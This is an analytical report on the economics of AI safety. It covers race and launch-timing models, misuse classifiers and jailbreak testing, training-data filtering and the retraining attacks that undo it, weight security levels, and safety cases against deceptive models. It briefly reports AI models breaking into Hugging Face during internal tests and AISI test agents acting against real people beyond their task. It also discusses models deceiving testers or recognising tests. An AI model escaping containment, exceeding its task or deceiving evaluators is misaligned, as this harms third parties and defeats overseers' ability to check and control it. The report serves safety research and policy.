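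A company has much less reason to spend money on AI safety than society does. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans alone. A developer that achieved this would collect almost none of that value. Jones concludes that AI companies' choices without intervention are almost certainly inefficient, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. His model strongly supports a shared standard or public funding, even when a safeguard would be a poor investment for any one company.

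### How long to wait

Bostrom, a philosopher who also co-wrote the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

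(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

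or immediately, if this is negative. The formula can be rearranged to show the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, which is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Faster safety research makes that level lower. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and the risks that remain at launch are:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
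| None | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If safety research makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even with a 50 percent chance of extinction. Raising the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year cuts both the delay before launch and the final risk by more than half. For anyone who accepts the framework, this is a strong argument for investing in safety early.

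The best launch date also depends on how people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life count for much less. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, this discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching. When research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, though the delay drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good.

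Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, typically for some months or a few years. This fits safety frameworks that require extra safeguards before release. But his model assumes that all the danger from AI itself comes at launch, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. A pause before release is much less useful if the system can escape while researchers are studying it.

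Bostrom acknowledges that the model leaves out future generations, and he doesn't claim that it settles what governments should do. Counting everyone who might live later would make extinction far worse without changing the number of deaths caused by delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, which is another case of risk compensation.

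### What changes if one careful developer leaves

A developer may accept that the total risk is too high and still argue that its own departure wouldn't help. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. The effect of one company's decision depends on how the other four respond:

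| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All five continue at 2% | 9.6% |
| One leaves and the others stay at 2% | 7.8% |
| One leaves and the others rise to 2.5% | 9.6% |
| One stays and cuts its risk to 0.4%, and the others stay at 2% | 8.1% |
| All five cut their risk to 0.4% | 2.0% |

If a developer at 2 percent risk leaves and nothing else changes, total risk falls by 1.8 percentage points, which is that developer's marginal risk. Its departure achieves nothing if the others each become slightly more dangerous, perhaps because they take over its customers and no longer have a careful rival to match. But the others could also become safer. In most versions of the race models, more competitors mean more risk, so a departure would ease the pressure on those that remain. Other developers would plausibly replace the sales of the one that left, but it is much less certain that they would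 replace the risk it added.

If its rivals don't respond at all, a careful company does slightly more good by leaving than by staying, since the total risk is 7.8 percent if it leaves and 8.1 percent if it stays. Staying becomes the better choice if the company lowers each rival's risk from 2 percent to below about 1.9 percent, which a single widely copied safeguard might achieve. But if its presence intensifies the race and raises each rival's risk to 2.5 percent, the total reaches 10 percent, which is worse than if all five companies had continued as before. The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier therefore depends more on its influence over rivals than on the quality of its own safeguards.

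The risks may not be independent, since developers use similar methods and could all miss the same flaw. In the extreme case where all five would fail in the same circumstances, the total risk is only 2 percent, but no company can change it by leaving or improving alone. It falls to 0.4 percent only if all five improve. Shared weaknesses therefore make a common standard more valuable and acting alone less useful.

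All five companies can use marginal risk as an excuse. Each can correctly say that its departure would remove less than 2 percentage points of the risk, even though together they create a risk of nearly 10 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which developers loosen their commitments to avoid falling behind, which speeds up development and gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. A company can answer this objection by conditionally committing to match its rivals' precautions, as Anthropic does in its current policy. Without such a commitment, the marginal risk argument would justify almost any level of risk, as long as competitors were equally reckless.

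### Who bears the risk and who decides

Jones's models give everyone the same consumption, and Bostrom mostly works with an average person, but real gains and losses would be less even. A developer's shareholders and staff would receive much of the profit, while a pandemic started with its model could kill people who had never used it. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept more risk in exchange for higher living standards. This supports moving faster only if the benefits reach them, and neither author's models show that they would.

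Most of the people exposed to the risk from frontier AI haven't agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Bostrom's heart patient has a much better reason to gamble than a passenger who is running late, but both get to choose, whereas a few AI companies are choosing for everyone.

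Häggström returns to the issue of consent in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention it at all. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population instead. Defenders of development could respond that people who die waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay either. This is a fair point about delay, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide, and it could equally support a public vote on how fast to proceed. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

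Companies also have a stake in the answer when they weigh these benefits and risks themselves. Häggström suspects that Amodei is vulnerable to motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". Its signatories don't agree on what should happen instead, since they include Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster development. The Center for AI Safety also signed, and its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's safety branding with its conduct.

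Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Even if that is true, a company can make these sacrifices and still underestimate the danger of its main product. He also says Anthropic would stop if it thought safe development was impossible, but the company would be judging the evidence against itself and could make the same mistake. Outside evaluators with full access, which he has proposed for the whole industry, would help because they could check a company's facts, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

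### Stopping until developers can show safety

Some people think nobody should build more capable systems until there is good evidence that they are safe. In the best-known version of this view, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they set no end date for the ban but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

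Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban that covers every developer because they estimate the risk to be very high. If each of five developers had a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, four of them could quit and the total risk would still be 90 percent. A careful company could therefore do little good by staying or by quitting. Others support an indefinite halt at much lower levels of risk because they consider even a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone an irresponsible gamble.

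The harm from waiting for proof of safety depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and the public would accept 1 percent. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the wait is 28 years, and on Bostrom's assumptions about half the people now alive would die of other causes during it. If research reduces the risk by 50 percent a year, the wait is just over four years and about a tenth would die. Many of these people would have died even without the wait, since AI wouldn't cure everything immediately. A halt might also slow safety research, if Amodei is right that researchers learn most from the strongest models.

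Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are serious risks for a badly designed pause, though Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are. When leading developers call a halt infeasible, part of the reason is their own unwillingness to join one.

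A leading company could pause alone for as long as its lead lasted. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the delays that are optimal in his model. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

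## What safeguards against misuse cost, as measured

A developer that keeps building has to pay for safeguards. In the two-company example, both companies adopted a standard without an agreement once the price was low enough. The best-documented fall in price is for the filters that stop models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that one version added 23.7 percent to computing costs, and a year later that its successor added about 1 percent.

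### How the filters work

The filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on artificial examples, as Anthropic later did for Claude Opus 4. A language model without safety training writes the examples from a list of rules called a "constitution", which allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised dangerous requests. They also include harmless text to teach it what not to block. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the constitution and retrain the classifier.

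The first generation had two classifiers, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer as it appeared. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set limit, the system cut the answer off. This let users start reading without waiting for a check on the whole text.

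Classifiers stopped far more attacks than training the model to refuse did. In a sample of attacks written by human testers, 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one trained to refuse. The 16 percent figure is low probably because testers had disguised their questions so heavily that they changed the meaning. The success rate was 2 percent with a classifier on requests and 0.5 percent with classifiers on both requests and answers.

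### The first generation and its successor

Sharma and colleagues' best-known results come from two different systems, and the one that human testers attacked was a strict prototype. The company invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten dangerous questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

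The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. It blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks with moderate overhead. But it covered only chemical weapons, and the human testers in the paper had attacked only the prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the practical version, and participants found one universal jailbreak. A system built the same way to cover the prototype's broader list of dangers refused about 1.7 percent of traffic. The first paper therefore didn't show that a single system could resist skilled people with low overhead.

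Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came much closer to showing this:

| | Prototype, 2025 | Practical version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests refused | About 44% | 0.38% more than before | 0.05% |
| Testing by people | About 4,720 hours | Public challenge | About 1,736 hours |
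| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |

The 1 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4, whereas the 23.7 percent was for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a bigger model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, they would mean a drop in annual filtering costs from $237 million to about $10 million.

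### What made the filters cheaper

Neither of the first-generation classifiers saw the whole conversation in context, so attackers could get the model to answer in terms that looked innocent without the request. This weakness made it harder to reduce the computation the safeguards needed. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and answer together, which was safer but used 50 percent more computation. They then reduced the computation in two steps. The table below gives computation relative to the old design, and counts a jailbreak as serious if it worked on more than five of eight dangerous questions.

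| Design | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

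In the third design, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a larger, better one. The small classifier can be fairly crude because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. Newer models and more efficient software produced much of the saving at this stage, and alone made the larger classifier three times cheaper to run. The small classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining cost because it still had to read everything.

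The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the protected model has already computed. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of values, called activations. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

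The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, and many harmful answers begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe toward flagging those harmless openings too. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the most weight in training to the passages the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word in a chemistry lesson wouldn't trigger it.

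In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of real traffic for a second check, which combined the probe's score with a full classifier's. The probe and the classifier tend to miss different attacks, so they work better together. The final system cost about a fortieth as much as the single large classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the original pair.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 serious jailbreaks in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the third design, but outside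 experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, which Anthropic describes as an 87 percent drop. Most of the improvement probably came from better training and settings, because the old design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. The design that used the least compute also refused slightly more than the two before it.

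An average over all traffic is a poor guide to how safeguards affect the people most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. If 1 percent of requests concern advanced biology or chemistry and all the wrongful refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that the system wrongly refuses 5 percent of those requests. A virologist could then see a wrongful refusal every day, while most other users would never see one.

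Exemptions for vetted institutions reduce this burden, but students and independent researchers may struggle to get them. Companies also have a reason to keep refusals low even if safety suffers, because customers notice refusals but rarely notice blocked attacks. Independent tests of both refusals and safety could counter this incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so a company can't do well on it just by refusing more.

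### How much effort an attacker needs

Outside testers have also found that the best safeguards now take much more effort to defeat. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes with one model but about seven hours with another released six months later. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

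Protection is uneven because developers have concentrated on the worst dangers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that runs these tests, gives a jailbreak time of five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He credits the gains to investment in defences. A model's general ability explains only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resists attack, so developers can't count on more capable models being harder to misuse.

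Cybersecurity safeguards have improved too. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The seven-hour figure was for a different danger, so the shorter time doesn't show that defences had weakened since December.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that $58 was enough to find universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,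 and estimated that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even $14,000 wouldn't deter a well-funded group. Still, the results impressed FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who had until recently been pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

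In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against biological weapons misuse at 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 tries on the first model and 11 on the second. But one success is far less useful than a universal jailbreak, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

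Making a weapon takes many steps, so partial protection can still help a lot. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If a novice had a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be about 0.6 percent. Real attackers may do better, because they can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, and one good jailbreak may work for every step.

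Attackers can also automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A measurement in expert hours can therefore go out of date even if the safeguard doesn't change, and developers have to keep paying to find and fix weaknesses.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Classifiers work only while the developer controls access to the model. Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some learned from unfiltered text, and others from text without material related to biological weapons.

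The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90 percent contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further review. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model and took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the main training text.

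The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which the University of Oxford (2025) puts at up to 25,000 papers. The filtered models resisted this retraining, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text had undone one of the earlier methods.

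But a user can restore much of what the filter removes by supplying documents. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could use it. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

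O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for simple facts, but less so when a novice has the right papers and needs help understanding them, a case closer to the danger that safety frameworks describe.

The experiment was also limited in scale. The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used only 0.06 percent as much text as the original training, so a determined group could mount a much larger attack. The models were small by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of the missing biology from related subjects, though O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this.

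Later studies of specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, are less encouraging. Some developers leave sequences from dangerous viruses out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that retraining could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains that some of this knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers after filtering. In October 2026, AISI found filtering in protein models effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against retraining. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filters slow or deter attackers but don't block them.

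Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users need. O'Brien and colleagues' tests of dangerous knowledge cover viral vectors, for example, which doctors use in gene therapy. A company that controls access to its model could give trusted researchers a version connected to a database of the missing material. Filtered models easily regain the knowledge from documents, which would be an advantage in this case.

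### Why open-weight models resist these safeguards

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on classifiers, since users can run the model without them. Training the model to refuse is little help either, because it usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and brief retraining can make that knowledge accessible again. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, the developer can't update the copies people already have. Filtering the training data is the most promising of these safeguards because it works before release, but it doesn't stop a capable attacker.

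Some developers of open-weight models don't provide even the protection that is available. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous version worked without changes.

Open-weight models limit what careful companies can achieve with their own classifiers. AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another recent open-weight model matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same delay applied to biology, a company's classifiers would keep a dangerous ability out of most people's reach for only about half a year, unless the developers of open-weight models also acted. Governments and companies could still use that time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws or screening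 orders for dangerous DNA.

### What a smaller developer would have to pay

The low running cost of classifiers doesn't include the work of building them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and the company paid testers $95,000 in the first prototype's trial alone. A small company can't spread these costs over as many users as a large one can. It might also have to repeat much of the research, because Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system. A company that builds on another developer's closed model can't add its own probe, because it has no access to the model's activations.

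Data filtering is easier to copy. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, and their filter used about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. But a developer with an existing model would have to train a new one from scratch to benefit fully.

Small teams have mostly gone without safeguards. Epoch AI found safeguards in 95 percent of frontier language models but in only 1.4 percent of other biological AI models, many of which are far less capable of helping a novice. Requiring every developer to run its own classifiers and pay for thousands of hours of testing would burden these teams heavily, often for little gain in safety. Applying the requirement only above a capability threshold would spare most of them. Shared classifiers and publicly funded testing would help the rest.

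Frontier developers have less excuse for weak safeguards. FAR.AI tested four models and found that every weakness was to a known type of attack that other companies were already defending against. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. For these companies, the remaining obstacle to resisting common attacks is mostly unwillingness to do the work. An attacker whom one company turns away can try a less careful competitor.

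## Security against states and assurance against misaligned models

Developers made misuse filters cheaper because they could count the attacks that got through and the harmless requests that the filters refused, then change the design. Two other safeguards remain inadequate despite a lot of work: protection of model weights against a determined state, and evidence that a model will behave as intended when it might be deceiving its testers.

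### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 to give developers and policymakers a shared language for threats and defences. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to Irregular's summary of *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

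| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to model weights, a typical measure against insiders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists physical security, insiders and the supply chain alongside cyber defence as areas SL5 must cover, since a state could recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

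The same agency could be the attacker at SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it gives stealing the weights a higher priority. On a routine operation, it will probably move on if the weights prove hard to steal, but with orders from the top it can keep trying for years.

No developer publishes its security level. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on FAR.AI's website, guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, and it is now old. The standards an auditor would need to give a better answer have only begun to appear. At a July 2026 workshop run by NIST, the US standards agency, speakers presented an SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 standard, and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST has also drafted a reference design for AI data centres,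 with an analysis of the gaps in their security, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

### Designing a facility for SL5

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. Its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The first version of the group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to frontier AI and contains 43 controls in 10 families. The group wants the industry to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it is itself working towards that target, so the target is weak evidence that anyone will reach SL5 by then.

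The first version covers facilities, hardware and staff, because those take longest to change. A company can rewrite an access rule in a week, but it can't easily move the walls of a finished data centre or replace every chip inside. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that operators are building at an unprecedented rate, which makes security work especially important now. A site that opens in 2028 without the right layout may never reach SL5 at a tolerable price. Early planning matters less for filters, because a company can retrain them after a model is finished.

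These sites are also unusually attractive targets, and the threat grows as models improve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place: the weights, and the training data and algorithms that produced them.

Some of the obstacles are outside a developer's control. The SL5 Task Force finds that current commercial AI chips fall short of what SL5 requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's ordinary processor to isolate memory and verify code, and the commercial designs aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, gives these jobs to the AI chip itself, but it is far from being a product that a company can order by the hundred thousand. One developer may have little influence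 over a chipmaker's plans, but several large customers with the same specification would have more, which is a practical reason to agree on a common standard early.

Running a finished model securely is much easier than doing research securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that only runs models. The facility's system is divided into strictly separate parts, some connected by data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction. The most sensitive components have minimal features, so engineers can prove mathematically that they work as specified. RAND concludes that developers could build the facility today with proven technology. But its software would be fixed, its connections limited and physical access restricted, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

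### How security slows research

Those restrictions would hamper researchers far more than customers. AI researchers constantly change their code, install outside software, and share results across large teams. On an isolated network, each of these can require approval or a manual transfer. Every person with broad access is also a possible route for a spy, so strong security means fewer people can work directly with the best models.

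Nobody has published a good measurement of how much productivity a whole company would lose under extreme security. To find out, Anthropic has built a small prototype of its main workflows under those conditions. In May 2026, after initial discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to test the loss of productivity, had begun using some of the necessary controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives no figure for the loss, and the project put little effort into physical security. This is progress, but Anthropic plans to start by isolating the running of models, which RAND had already judged possible.

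AISI also had to delay some of its own testing to improve security. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people on the internet, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume by 1 October, about eight weeks after AISI announced the incident. Several teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so tighter control may make some tests less realistic.

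Even a modest loss of speed matters in a close race. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and adopts security that slows its research by 20 percent, while its rivals change nothing. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, and the lead is gone after 15 months. If every rival accepts the same slowdown, the order of the companies doesn't change. This is the two-company problem again, with slower research as the main drawback of the safety measures.

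A shared regime could also reduce the security developers need, provided it includes the states most likely to steal models. A government that fears falling behind has a strong reason to make theft a top priority. If rival governments had agreed on limits and could inspect each other's data centres, they would have less to fear, and a theft could end the agreement. The security required might then drop from SL5 to SL4. Slower development would also leave more time to finish secure facilities before anyone trained the models that needed them.

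An agreement among American companies wouldn't have this effect, because a foreign intelligence agency would want the weights as much as before. Such an agreement could only spread the costs. A weak international agreement might even make theft more attractive, since a state that stole an advanced model while everyone else held back would gain a larger lead. Criminals would still try to steal weights under any treaty, so SL3 would remain a sensible minimum. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for both stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The two are complementary, because inspectors could steal secrets from a poorly protected site.

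### What a developer would have to show

Strong security keeps outsiders away from a model but does little to show whether the model itself can be trusted. A developer that wants to rely on a model for important work needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. If the model might deceive its testers, the safety case can't rest on good behaviour in tests alone, because a deceptive model would behave well too.

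Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how such an argument can fit together. It distinguishes misalignment that the company already knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and "pervasive" misalignment from the kind that appears only in certain contexts. Its main claims are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- The misalignment already known is unlikely to cause much harm.
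- Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
- Hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts has a low expected harm.
- If a model is misaligned anyway, monitoring and other controls may still prevent a catastrophe.

The last claim is weakest if a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The company considers its controls only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. Much of the argument therefore depends on the third claim, that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would undermine the assessment of their behaviour, and that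 their properties might change suddenly as they grow, which would undermine the evidence from earlier models.

A simple formula shows how much a successful test is worth. Let p be the chance that a model is deceptive before the test, and m the chance that a deceptive model would pass. If honest models always pass, the chance that a model is deceptive after it passes is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If p and m are both 10 percent, passing the test lowers the chance of deception to 1.1 percent. If m is instead 90 percent, passing lowers it only to 9.1 percent. The developer sees the same result in both cases and has to know m to interpret it, but nobody has a good estimate of m for a frontier model that became deceptive on its own.

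Researchers try to estimate how often audits miss misalignment by auditing model organisms, which are models that they have deliberately made misaligned. If an auditing team finds the planted fault in 18 of 20 such models, that suggests a miss rate of about 10 percent. But a fault that researchers know how to plant may be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training. Anthropic has tested its own alignment arguments this way, though less extensively than it intended.

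Adding more tests helps a lot only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent tests that each miss 30 percent of deceptive models would together miss only 2.7 percent. But if deceptive models pass because they recognise that they are being tested, the same models could pass all three tests, and the combined miss rate would still be close to 30 percent.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

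If testing can't establish whether a model is misaligned, a developer can monitor the model while it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is usually another AI model. It reads the first model's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The monitor can block an action before it causes harm.

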